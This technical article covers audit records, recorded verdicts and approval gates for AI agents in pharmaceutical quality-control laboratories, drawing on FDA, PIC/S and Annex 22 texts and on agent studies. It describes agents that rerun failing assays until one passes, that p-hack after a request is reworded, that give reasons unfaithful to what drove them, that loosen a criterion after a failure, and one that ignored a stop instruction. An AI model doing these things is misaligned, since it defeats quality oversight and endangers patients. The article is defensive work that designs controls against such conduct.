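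In the last case, every name in the record is correct. Many laboratories would rent a model from a supplier and reach it over the internet by a product name. If the supplier replaces the model behind that name, the account and logs look the same as before, but different software is choosing the runs. Under clause 10 of the European Commission's annex, firms should change a computerised system only in a controlled manner, and clause 3.1 requires a formal agreement with any third party that modifies one. Under the more specific draft, the contract should cover how the supplier releases new versions and whether the firm can test them first. A laboratory therefore needs a version identifier that the supplier promises never to reuse. Without one, it can't show which software made the request, even if its own logs are careful. Fixing the version may not be enough, since a supplier can also change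 the hidden instructions or filters around a model.

### What to keep from an agent's request

PIC/S treats a record as complete when it holds the information critical to recreating the event. For an analysis, its examples include the raw data, the audit trail, the run's configuration settings, and every processing run. By the same test, a complete record of an agent's request has seven items.

| Item | What it covers | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
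|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier's fixed identifier | Whether the software had changed since the firm tested it |
| Instructions | The firm's standing instructions and anything a person typed | Whether somebody told the agent to repeat failing assays |
| Inputs | Every result and document the model received, as it received them | Whether it had the failing result before it made the request |
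| Tools offered | All the commands available, used or not | Whether it could have reported the failure instead of requesting a new run |
| Settings | Those that control randomness and length | Whether the firm ran the model as it had validated it |
| Full output | All text and commands, including abandoned attempts | Whether the request was the first attempt or the fifth |
| Time | Of each input and each output | The order of events |

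The record needs the text of the inputs the agent read, as well as a link to their source. Suppose the agent requested a repeat test because it read a failing result of 94.7%, and somebody later reprocessed the injection and got 95.1%. A reviewer who follows the link will see a passing result and won't know why the agent asked for a repeat. Another reason to keep the text is that, under draft Chapter 4 from PIC/S, firms should define as raw data at least all the data on which they base quality decisions.

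The instruction file on the server may also differ from what the model received. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) explain that during long sessions new material fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and instructions may get less attention or drop out. They therefore had the agent reread its system instructions at the start of each new round of work. A laboratory could do the same, but should still store the exact text that its software sent with each call.

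Some suppliers return only a summary of the reasoning text that a model generates before its answer. The log should label the summary as such, so that nobody mistakes it for the original.

### Why a rerun cannot replace the stored output

It may seem cheaper to keep the inputs and run the model again if an inspector asks. But a language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and usually picks each one at random from a list of weighted candidates. If candidate $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

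$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is one of the settings in the table. Suppose that after the failing result there are only two candidates, "repeat" with a score of 2.0 and "report" with 1.5. At $T = 1$ the model picks "repeat" 62% of the time, and at $T = 0.5$ it does so 73% of the time. A reviewer who reruns the request once at $T = 1$ has a 38% chance of getting "report", and might conclude that the agent had handled the failure properly.

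The same prompt can produce different text even as $T$ approaches zero, when the model should always pick the candidate with the highest score. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave one open model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The server groups requests from different users, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that group size made no difference, and all 1,000 answers matched. A laboratory that runs its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model usually can't.

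Even a perfect match would be a new record with today's date, but the rules require the original. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model long before the retention period ends.

Reruns are more useful for testing whether a failing result leads the model to request a repeat. A reviewer could submit the stored request 50 times unchanged and 50 times with the failing 94.7% changed to 99.8%. If the model requests a repeat 41 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the failing result very probably makes this model request repeats. The comparison measures a tendency, so it can't establish what happened on one afternoon in March, but it doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

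### The agent's explanation as a record

Under the PIC/S guidance, a contemporaneous record should attest to what somebody decided and why, "i.e. what influenced the decision at that time". An agent can, with little effort, produce a fluent paragraph that looks like such a record for every request.

The quantum-chemistry study by Lee and Rondinelli, from a research laboratory with no GMP duties, shows how much such a log can record. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, calculated the energies that molecules absorb when their electrons move to higher states. Each calculation requires choosing which electrons and orbitals to treat in detail, and experts normally use their judgment to do this. The agent made these choices without human approval. It had to base each one on a published precedent, a written "decision ladder" of remedies for common failures, or chemical intuition that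 it flagged as such, and log its reasoning in an append-only file for each molecule. It could overrule the ladder or a precedent if it stated what it was overruling and pointed to something checkable in the same output.

With the ladder, the agent produced verified matches for 246 of 558 reference energies, compared with 139 without it, and the average error fell slightly. These scores cover only the energies, so they can't show whether the logged reasons were the real ones.

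Another test in the study showed a gap in this kind of log. The agent had to reproduce the reference calculations from the full published details. Its software weighted the molecular states differently from the original software, and the ladder documented the difference, but the agent overlooked it in multiple cases. The average error was 45.1 millielectronvolts for the 56 states with the wrong weighting, and 8.1 for the 22 where the agent corrected it. Requiring an agent to explain every decision does little to catch a choice it never treated as a decision, which in a quality-control laboratory might be a default integration setting it left unchanged.

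A reader can check that a precedent cited in the log exists and fits the molecule, but can't tell from the citation whether the agent would have chosen differently without it. The researchers told the agent not to use anything it already knew from the reference database, in case its training had included the answers, but they rightly describe this restriction as only a partial control. Readers can't yet examine the log itself, because the September 2026 manuscript has a placeholder where the link should be. The date on which the researchers accessed the model is also missing.

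*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested directly whether a model's stated reasoning matches what drove its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

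These figures are probably too pessimistic for difficult tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests with harder clues for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use a clue, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. A failing assay, however, is an easy clue, because a model can register that 94.7 is below 95.0 without writing anything down. A model that requests a run because of the failure could well give a slow decline across batches as the reason instead, and that decline might even be real.

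People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and laboratories routinely accept written reasons from analysts. But an analyst signs hers, and an investigator can question her and compare her answers with what colleagues saw. A model questioned a month later generates a new explanation from the text it is given, and it has no record of the original request unless somebody supplies the log.

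Like the rest of the transcript, the agent's explanation is evidence of what the model wrote. A reviewer can also check its claims, for example by looking up the six results if the agent cites a decline over six batches. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent made the request, though it is more useful when it is incriminating. "The result failed, so a repeat may pass" justifies an investigation at once, but an agent isn't cleared just because its explanation never mentions the failure. The form for an AI-initiated run should label this field "stated reason" and show beside it the results the agent had received when it made the request. The laboratory's software should fill in those results from the tool-call log, not from the model's text.

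## Recorded verdicts

A reviewer who can't rely on an agent's stated reason can rely more on the laboratory's own checks. Whenever software or a person compares data with a limit, the laboratory can store a verdict, which is the recorded outcome (pass, fail or undecided) of a named check against a criterion fixed beforehand.

A verdict has six parts. For the tablet that assayed at 94.7%, they might look like this:

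| Part | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Assay against the release specification | "Pass" might refer to the tablet or to the instrument |
| Version | Rule 12, version 3 | Nobody can repeat the comparison as it stood that day |
| Data examined | Injection 7, first processing, with the file's hash | Somebody can attach a later processing's pass to the first one |
| Criterion | 95.0% to 105.0% | Somebody can widen the limits afterwards |
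| Outcome | Fail | Each reader has to judge the number afresh |
| Time | 14:02, with the time zone | Nobody can show that the failure came before the request for a repeat |

The measured result is the number, 94.7%, which would pass against a lower limit of 90.0%. A recommendation is advice on what to do next, such as "inject again, the peak looks distorted". The quality unit makes the batch decision, which doesn't follow automatically from any one verdict. According to FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a failing result doesn't necessarily mean that the batch must be rejected. A low result inside the limits still calls for caution, because the medicine may lose strength and drop below the limit before it expires.

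Readers can easily mistake an agent's recommendation for a verdict. "The chromatogram looks acceptable" reads like a pass, but it isn't based on any criterion, so the laboratory's software should record it as a recommendation. A model can produce a verdict if the laboratory has fixed the model's version, the question it is given and the rule that turns its output into pass, fail or undecided.

### Why the criterion comes first

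Suppose a laboratory limits the relative standard deviation of the standard's peak areas to 2.0%. A run gives 2.1%, and somebody finds a respectable article arguing that 2.5% is adequate. The article may well be right, but nobody would have looked for it if the result had been 1.9%, and no run can fail if the laboratory changes the limit whenever the data miss it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the same fault in research, where it is called p-hacking. A researcher tries one reasonable analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result, then reports only that one. Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering, which means committing to an analysis plan before they see the data. The paper argues that preregistration fails when a language model performs the analysis, because a researcher can run and revise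 the analysis on any released model as often as she likes before registering it.

A quality-control laboratory has the same weakness when the data already exist. An agent with access to last year's chromatograms could try ten integration settings on them and propose the one with the most favourable result as the "predefined" setting. Its approval date would be genuine, and only the tool-call log would show the ten trials. The laboratory therefore has to show that it approved the criterion before any person or agent tried it on those data.

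### What the FDA expects after a failing result

The FDA calls a result out of specification (OOS) if it falls outside the product's specifications or acceptance criteria. The firm must investigate an OOS result, as it must any unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already rejected the batch.

The investigation starts in the laboratory. Under the FDA guidance, the supervisor should have no preconceived idea of the cause. She checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference standards, and where possible examines the original solutions before anyone discards them. Reinjecting a solution is legitimate at this stage to test a particular hypothesis, such as a brief instrument fault. An analyst who knows of an obvious error shouldn't finish the analysis just to see the result.

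If no laboratory error is found at this stage, the quality unit leads a wider investigation that includes production. This may involve retesting another portion of the original sample, often with a different analyst. A written procedure should set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the firm should not change that number in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after these retests, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. Once it has rejected the batch, it can test as often as it likes to find the cause, presumably because a passing result can no longer reverse the rejection.

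The firm may invalidate a failing result only if somebody observes and documents an event in the test that could reasonably have caused it. A passing retest is not such an event. A statistical test for outliers isn't one either, at least for a chemical assay, because it measures how far a result lies from the others and doesn't identify the cause.

The guidance also warns against using an average to hide a failure. With limits of 90% to 110%, an original result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure. An original result of 80% and retests of 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest an unreliable measurement. In both cases the quality unit should judge the individual results. Averaging is acceptable when the method specifies it beforehand, as when an assay uses the mean of two or three consecutive injections from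 one preparation. An agent that adds a third injection after seeing the results of the first two has changed the test. The FDA treats the specified mean as one test and one result, so it should get one verdict.

Some investigations neither find a cause nor confirm the failure. In the FDA's example, the first assay gives 89.5% against a lower limit of 90.0%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, production was normal, and the other tests on the batch agree with the retests. The quality unit might then release the batch, but it has to give the 89.5% full consideration, and the result stays in the record.

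### Five chances to pass

Seven passes can count for a lot when every retest in a fixed set must pass. The FDA objects to repeating a test until it passes, which means accepting any one pass.

Suppose some tablets really contain 94.5% of the stated dose, the lower limit is 95.0%, and the method's results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. About one result in five will then reach 95.0% by chance. If the repeats are independent, the chance of at least one pass in five is

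$$1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$$

| Repeats allowed | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The same tablets would pass seven retests out of seven only about once in 78,000 attempts, because $0.2^7$ is 0.0000128.

Real repeats are rarely fully independent. Five injections from one badly diluted vial share the dilution error, so the chance of passing by luck may stay closer to 20%. Reprocessing can raise that chance above the formula's estimate, because an agent that searches through baselines for one that passes isn't choosing at random.

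How strong the evidence from a pass is depends on whether the record keeps every verdict. The failing tablets pass 20% of the time and good tablets pass 99% of the time, so good tablets are about five times as likely to pass a single test. If the agent may try up to five times and report only a pass, the failing tablets produce that report 67% of the time and good tablets almost always do, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5. If the record instead shows three fails followed by a pass, the failing tablets produce that sequence 10% of the time and good tablets about once in a million. The full record is then strong evidence against the batch, even though it includes a pass, unless the investigation finds a shared cause such as a faulty instrument.

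### When another attempt costs almost nothing

An analyst who wants five repeats has to prepare solutions and find time on the instrument, and a colleague may ask what she is doing. An agent can request the repeats with five commands, and it doesn't need the instrument if it only reprocesses stored data.

Researchers in data analysis have begun to treat this as a separate risk. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) discusses tests in which a company compares two versions of a product. It notes that with agents, each further comparison takes very little effort. It quotes a request to look for valid reasons to remove one date from the data, and cites other work in which coding agents that had refused to p-hack did so when the request was reworded this way. The laboratory equivalent would be "find a justification for excluding injection 7". The team behind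 the A/B tests now audits completed sessions for such exclusions, for searches through different measures and time windows, and for experiments that somebody extended after seeing the results. A laboratory could search its tool-call logs for the same patterns.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026), which proposes a replay method for detecting selective reporting, concludes that agents' self-corrections can't provide statistical guarantees about the agents' selective behaviour. A well-behaved agent may refuse to keep trying until it gets a pass, which is welcome, but laboratories still need to count the attempts.

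Attempts can accumulate quickly when an agent runs an instrument unattended. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose injections for a chromatograph with a mass spectrometer while screening 28 reaction mixtures in a research laboratory. In one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It also decided which samples to inject again and flagged one injection as a poor draw, which the researchers then left out of their measurement of product. In a GMP laboratory, that exclusion would need a documented cause.

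The campaign had a limit of 20 injections. About 20 minutes after approving it, the researcher raised the limit to 30 so that the agent could measure every sample. The change went directly into the campaign record because the interface had no way to amend an approved limit. The reason was innocent, and the campaign used only 20 injections, but a retest limit that somebody can raise this way doesn't meet the FDA's expectation of a number set in advance.

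The laboratory should count verdicts by sample and by batch, because an agent could spread five repeats over five requests, and a count by request would show only one verdict for each. Anyone who opens the latest verdict should see the earlier ones beside it. The laboratory should also record aborted runs, with an entry such as "Undecided: run aborted at 4.2 minutes", so that the count includes them.

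### The third outcome

A check sometimes lacks the information needed for a verdict. The sample weight may be missing, or two peaks may overlap so badly that the software can't separate them. If the system allows only pass and fail, somebody has to record one of them anyway.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers recorded verdicts in its section on confidence. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to its answer. Under clause 9.1, the system should log this score for each prediction or classification during testing, where applicable. Under clause 9.2, models should have a threshold so that they predict or classify only when suitable. If the score is very low, the firm should consider whether the model should mark the outcome as "undecided".

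The wording is fairly weak, and clause 9.1 covers only testing, so a firm could log scores during validation and discard them in daily use. Storing the score and the threshold in each verdict would be better, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether a result passed easily or barely. The wording may also change, since Pharmaceutical Online reports about 1,300 comments on the draft. In one of them, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objects that a classification is itself a prediction and wants clause 9.1 limited to classification models.

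A confidence score of 0.95 is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it gives that score are right. ISPE names the Brier score as a measure of calibration. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. A model that gives 0.95 to 100 answers and gets 80 right has a Brier score of 0.18. If it had given each answer 0.80, its Brier score would be 0.16. When a language model writes "I am 95% confident", the number is part of its generated text, and the laboratory would have to test it against known answers before using it in a threshold.

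An undecided verdict needs an owner and a next step. According to Pharmaceutical Online's reading of clause 9.2, the threshold determines which cases reach a person. If the agent can instead resubmit undecided cases until one passes, the undecided verdict only gives it more attempts. The laboratory should also distinguish "the check examined the data and couldn't decide" from "the check didn't run", because a server crash, for example, provides no evidence about the tablets.

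### Setting the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a model classifies the baseline of each chromatogram as acceptable or not. The laboratory wants no more than 1% of the model's verdicts to be wrong. It has 1,000 chromatograms that experts have already classified and that were not used to train the model.

| Threshold | Decided | Undecided | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
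| 0.50 | 1,000 | 0 | 40 | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.80 | 930 | 70 | 16 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 850 | 150 | 6 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 300 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The laboratory chooses a threshold of 0.95, which means a person has to look at 300 chromatograms in every 1,000. At 0.90, there were 6 errors in 850, or 0.7%, but with so few errors, another set of chromatograms might have produced ten. The last column gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the count, at 95% confidence, and at 0.90 it is above 1%. Under clause 5.2 of the draft, there should also be enough test data to calculate the results with adequate statistical confidence. If looking at 300 chromatograms is too much work, the laboratory needs a better model or a larger set of examples, since a lower threshold wouldn't meet its own requirement.

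The overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter. If 50 of the 1,000 baselines are unacceptable, a model that approves everything has an error rate of only 5% but misses every unacceptable one. The laboratory should set a separate limit on how many unacceptable baselines the model can approve.

The laboratory chose 0.95 because it did best on these chromatograms, so it can't use the same ones to prove that 0.95 works. It needs a fresh set, with acceptance criteria and a test plan approved before the test starts, as clauses 4.2 and 7.2 of the draft would require. If the model fails that test and somebody tries 0.97 on the same data, then 0.98, the laboratory is testing into compliance. Clause 6.3 helps expose this because the firm should record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.

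### A language model that could adjust the analysis

In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) gave a language model something close to these three outcomes, along with limited permission to change the check. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supervised a fixed analysis script at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company. The data were 203 optical spectra of thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, from a research campaign with no GMP duties.

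The script calculates the Urbach energy, which describes how gradually a film's absorption of light fades below the energy at which the film starts to absorb strongly. In that range the absorption $\alpha$ should depend on the photon energy $h\nu$ as

$$\ln \alpha = \frac{h\nu}{E_U} + C$$

so a plot of $\ln \alpha$ against energy gives a straight line, and its slope gives the Urbach energy $E_U$. The script fits a line in a narrow window just below the absorption edge and widens the window if the fit is poor. It accepts the first fit with at least eight points, a positive slope and an $R^2$ of at least 0.995. ($R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line, and 1 is perfect.) If no window qualifies, the script returns nothing.

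The agent ran the script on each spectrum in a fresh session, without access to earlier results. It could accept the value, adjust the settings and rerun the script up to three times, or return no value. It could not lower the $R^2$ criterion below 0.989, and it had to keep the upper end of the window within 0.08 electronvolts of the edge. It could not alter the spectrum, and the script still did the calculation. The record for each spectrum included every change and the reason for it, the outcome of each attempt, and hashes of the data and the script.

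| Outcome | Spectra |
|---|---|
| Script returned a value and the agent kept it | 183 |
| Agent only lowered the $R^2$ criterion | 9 |
| Agent only moved or resized the window | 3 |
| Agent moved the window and lowered the criterion | 4 |
| No value | 4 |

The agent thus recovered 16 of the 20 failures. Wakabayashi and Ogawa report neither a comparison with human experts nor an independent measurement of the films, so it is unknown how many of those 16 values are right. The closest comparison is in the chromatography study by Liu and colleagues, which used a different model on a different task. Three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product and found it consistent with the data, and a synthesised reference sample confirmed it.

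The 183 accepted values are also weak evidence of the agent's judgement, since a program that accepted every value the script returned would have the same score. Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that the study doesn't show whether the agent can catch an analysis that finishes normally but returns a wrong value. That error is more dangerous for a quality-control laboratory than a missing value, which is easier to notice.

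The repairs call for some caution. Sample 177 came out at 1,573 millielectronvolts, while the other 15 repaired values lie between 146 and 585. Its fit used nine points, and wider windows showed curvature. The agent noted this but accepted the value. The value may be correct, but a rule requiring a person to review extreme values would have prevented the agent from accepting it on its own.

### Whether a GMP laboratory could accept the adjustment

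The study's safeguards would suit a GMP laboratory well because the raw data stay unchanged, the limits on adjustment are written down, and a reviewer can see every attempt. The difficulty is that in 13 of the 16 repairs the agent lowered the criterion after the spectrum had failed it. In at least five of those, the accepted fit had an $R^2$ below 0.990, just above the lowest value allowed.

If 0.989 is good enough, the laboratory should apply it to every spectrum from the start, not introduce it only when a spectrum fails. The best defense of the agent is that it required more evidence when it lowered the threshold. The fitted region had to join the absorption edge, and small changes to the window could not change the answer much. A laboratory could reasonably approve this two-step criterion in advance. But software can check the answer's stability without a language model, so the model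 would only need to judge the shape of the spectrum.

Moving the window is easier to defend, and resembles moving a baseline within a range that the laboratory has validated. It can still bias the results if the agent adjusts only the analyses that fail. The gallium oxide films had no specification to meet, so the agent had no passing result to aim for, but a tablet must meet a specification. If an agent re-examines every failing assay of 94.7% and no passing assay of 95.3%, the errors it corrects will mostly be those that counted against the batch, even if each correction is sound. The laboratory could reduce this bias by having the agent settle the integration before the software calculates the assay, and by hiding the specification from the agent.

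An adjustment could be acceptable as a proposal if the original result stayed recorded as a fail, the adjusted analysis received its own verdict under a rule approved beforehand, and a qualified person decided whether the second result counts. The laboratory would first have to test the rule on samples of known strength, including some that should fail. Letting a language model make the adjustment on its own in a critical step would conflict with the current draft of Annex 22, and relaxing the criterion after a failure would be hard to justify even if a person did it.

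The agent's option to return no value is easier to adapt to regulated laboratories. In the gallium oxide study, Wakabayashi and Ogawa suggest that a missing value could lead to a repeat measurement or be left out of the search for better films. A manufacturer can't leave out a required assay, so a missing value would leave the batch unreleased until somebody finds out why the analysis failed.

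## Approval gates and how they are tested

An audit trail does not stop an agent from reading the failing 94.7% result and requesting a repeat a minute later. The trail will show both events in the right order, but the instrument will still run the repeat. To prevent this, a laboratory needs an approval gate, a point in the workflow where software blocks a request until stated conditions are met. For a repeat, the conditions might be that a supervisor has opened an investigation and the quality unit has approved a retest.

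Weaker controls can look much like an approval gate on a flow chart, but they let the run go ahead with the condition unmet. One is a warning, where the chromatography data system (CDS) displays "this sample has a failing result" and the requester clicks to continue. Another is a written procedure that requires analysts to open the investigation first, which works if they follow it. An instruction in a language model's prompt, such as "never request a repeat without an investigation number", is also a written procedure, and the model will probably follow it. A laboratory may well want all of these controls.

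Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe a coating machine whose control software rejected three of an agent's uploads because the machine was in local mode. The agent's instructions were to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed. The software's gate kept the recipes out of the machine even though the agent didn't follow its instructions.

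### The system checks in Part 11

Three of the controls in § 11.10 come close to describing an approval gate, though Part 11 doesn't use the word "gate". The table paraphrases the current eCFR text and applies it to an agent's request for an assay.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| (f) Operational checks | Enforce the permitted sequence of steps, as appropriate | The CDS won't inject samples until the system suitability test passes | A run in the right order on the wrong sample |
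| (g) Authority checks | Let only authorized individuals use the system, sign, alter records or perform the operation | The agent's account can submit a request but can't approve one | A bad request from an account that may make requests |
| (h) Device checks | Determine, as appropriate, whether data or instructions come from a valid source | The CDS accepts the agent's commands only from one registered server | A request from that server that the model made because of misleading text |

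The words "as appropriate" give a firm some discretion in (f) and (h), but they don't appear in (g). UCSF's *21 CFR Part 11 Compliance*, a university's summary of the rules, treats operational checks as necessary when the order of events is important. The order is clearly important for a retest, which should follow the first phase of the investigation.

A device check can confirm which machine sent a command, but not what led the model to generate it. The agent might have read the comment "repeat if low" in an old sample record and treated it as an instruction. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) designed a gate with this problem in mind in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. Their agent writes and runs control code for a physics experiment that traps single ions. They assume that the agent isn't malicious, but that bad reasoning or stray text in a log could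 lead it to send a command that damages the equipment.

### Approving actions, limits or exceptions

Before building a gate, the laboratory has to decide whether people will approve every action, a set of limits within which the AI may take many actions, or only the requests that software flags as exceptional.

Approving every action gives the tightest control, provided that each approval covers one exact request. In the ion-trap system, no command reaches the hardware without a token, a digital permission that stops matching if anything in the command changes. This matching would prevent the mix-up in which Rossi approved a test on batch 12 and the scheduling agent ran batch 13. A token from the automatic check also works only once, and two simultaneous commands can't share it.

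When people issue all the tokens, the main drawback is the time it takes. If an agent makes 200 requests a week and a careful check takes six minutes, someone has to spend 20 hours a week on approvals and will be tempted to rush. People can also miss a pattern when they approve requests one at a time, just as they can when they review runs one at a time.

Wang and colleagues also let an operator issue a token that can be reused up to a quota and remains valid across sessions. This is convenient for calibrating an ion trap, but in a quality-control laboratory, a token good for ten uses could authorise ten attempts at a passing result. An approval to retest should therefore permit only the number of tests in the written procedure.

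When people approve limits, they make one decision and the software applies it many times. The 20-injection limit in the chromatography campaign by Liu and colleagues was one such approval. The ion-trap system uses limits for most of its work. It runs the agent's script in a simulation, lists every operation the script would perform, and compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limit for that device. It blocks the script if any value is too high, and otherwise issues the token automatically. This takes very little human time once the limits are set, but it lets through any script within them, sensible or not.

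Approvals can also go out of date. The ion-trap system stores a hash of each script that passes, so that an identical script can skip the simulation. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old script still passes until the operator cancels the stored approval by hand, because the software doesn't detect the change. Wang and colleagues accept this because re-simulating every script after each change would slow down routine tuning. A regulated laboratory could store the version number of the limits with each approval and have the gate reject any approval with an old number.

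Approval of exceptions reserves people's time for unusual requests. The ion-trap software sends a request to a person if it involves a device without configured limits or if the simulation is inconclusive, and blocks the request in the meantime. If 10 of the 200 weekly requests are exceptions, checking them takes one hour instead of 20. The weakness is that nobody checks an unusual request that the software classes as ordinary.

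The ion-trap simulation assumes that every measurement of light during an experiment returns a count of zero, so it never examines branches that a script takes only on a higher count. A separate check rejects scripts with a recognisable branch of this type, but it may miss the same logic expressed indirectly. Simulating every branch soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no measurements in a row already give 1,024 possible paths.

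The equivalent in an assay would be a script with the line "if the result is below 95.0%, inject again". A simulation that always returns 99.8% would show only one injection, so the gate would pass a script that tests into compliance. A gate in a quality-control laboratory should therefore reject any script whose next injection depends on a result, unless the approved method contains that rule.

Most laboratories will probably need a mixture of limits and human approval. Limits could cover first tests by approved methods on samples that have no result yet. A person could review any request involving a sample that already has a result, whether passing or failing. Reviewing only the requests that involve failing results would introduce the same bias as re-examining only failing assays.

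### Why the gate sits outside the agent

Instructions make a model more likely to follow a rule but don't guarantee that it will. A model told not to repeat a run might still do so once in 1,000 opportunities. A check inside the agent's own program is little better if the agent can write and run code, since it may be able to skip or edit the check. The gate should be a separate program, running under an account that the agent can't use, and every route to the instrument should pass through it.

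In the ion-trap laboratory, the agent can connect only to the filter. Wang and colleagues disabled the functions that would let it open a command line or forward a connection to another machine. During the initial deployment, however, they kept a separate path that bypasses the filter. Developers often need such a path and can easily forget about it afterwards. In a quality-control laboratory, an analyst's open session or a direct connection to the database could create a similar bypass.

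The agent also shouldn't be able to change the data the gate relies on. If it can mark an investigation as complete or reset the retest count, it can satisfy the gate's conditions itself. The gate should apply to people too, because an agent that can't order a repeat could still ask Rossi to start one. On the coating machine, the interlocks (hardware rules that block dangerous actions) apply equally to commands from the agent and from the operators' panels.

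### A gate on a sputtering system

The coating machine in the study by Penkov and colleagues uses sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and the atoms settle on a surface as a thin film. The agent had to write recipes for an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers on glass, with a target thickness of 6.85 nanometres per pair. The study took place in a research laboratory with no GMP duties.

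The agent accessed the machine through a bridge with 17 tools in three tiers. Twelve tools only read information, four validated, uploaded, started or aborted a recipe, and one sent commands directly to a device. The agent's key covered the first two tiers. The server checked every command against the key's tier, so a command above the agent's tier would have failed before reaching the hardware. The server could also cap the tier of every key in the installation.

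To keep the scoring data out of the agent's control, people measured each mirror and attached the results to the laboratory notebook themselves. They used X-ray reflectivity, which gives layer thickness from the angles at which the mirror reflects. The agent could read and write only its own project in the notebook. The researchers set the pass mark, a difference of at most 3%, before any deposition.

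The agent calculated how long to deposit each layer by dividing its thickness by the recorded deposition rate. For carbon this was

$$t = \frac{0.785 \times 6.85 \text{ nm}}{0.04030 \text{ nm/s}} \approx 133.4 \text{ s}$$

where 0.785 is carbon's share of each pair. The recipe passed validation with no findings, but the carbon was in fact building up about 30% faster than the record stated. After two failed mirrors, the agent received the measured thicknesses. It estimated new rates, added a delay of 6.07 seconds at the start of each layer, and cut the carbon time to 103.55 seconds.

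| Mirror | Recipe | Mean thickness of a pair | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded rates | 8.254 nm | 20.5% (fail) |
| 2 | Same recipe | 8.191 nm | 19.6% (fail) |
| 3 | First correction | 6.695 nm | 2.26% (pass) |
| 4 | Second correction | 6.796 nm | 0.79% (pass) |

The corrections are impressive, but four mirrors is a small sample. The study also lacks its planned control, a mirror made from a recipe that a person wrote in the same software, so it can't show whether a person would have needed the same corrections. People amended the agent's instructions seven times and changed the underlying model after the first chamber run, so the results describe the agent with a good deal of human help.

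The gate did not prevent the two failed mirrors because it has no model of the film. It could check that the recipe was well formed, but not that 133.4 seconds was the right time. It also allowed a complete run on an empty holder because the machine has no sensor to detect the glass. Before the chamber runs, one researcher found that the argon and nitrogen valve labels were swapped in the configuration. Any recipe that followed those labels would have passed every check and opened the wrong valve.

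Measurements after deposition caught the wrong thickness, and a same-day check caught the missing glass. A quality-control laboratory has fewer ways to catch such errors, because the run is itself the measurement. If an agent requests an assay with the wrong dilution, the only result is a wrong number that may look plausible. The nearest equivalent to the X-ray scan is a control sample of known strength, run in the same sequence, that the agent can't choose or alter.

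Nobody deliberately tried to break through the tiers. Penkov and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the gate would resist such an attempt. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software and the notebook, but the paper lists 16 defects, most of them in those products. One bears directly on gates. The validator didn't check parameter names, so a recipe with a wrong parameter name passed and then failed on the machine.

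### Checking the whole request

The sputtering validator checks a whole recipe at once, but many agents send their commands one at a time, and each command can be valid even if the combination is not. For example, an agent might select the method for 50 mg tablets and then a sample of 100 mg tablets, both of which are approved entries in the system. The assay result would be near 200%, an obvious error. If the agent instead paired the right method with the wrong lot of standard, the error might be only half a percent.

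*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that checks requests against a schema, a machine-readable definition of a valid request, including its fields, their types and the permitted values. Many systems already have schemas for their tools. The paper calls these systems "schema-described" if an agent can also act in ways the schema doesn't cover, and "schema-gated" if nothing runs unless it validates. The proposal extends validation from single commands to the complete workflow, so that software checks all the steps and the links between them before the first one starts.

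The agent can discuss the plan freely, but it must then produce a structured request with the workflow's identifier, its version and every parameter. This request is also well suited to human approval because it specifies exactly what will run. If a person instead approves a chat message such as "I'll retest batch 12 with the usual method", the software has to interpret "usual".

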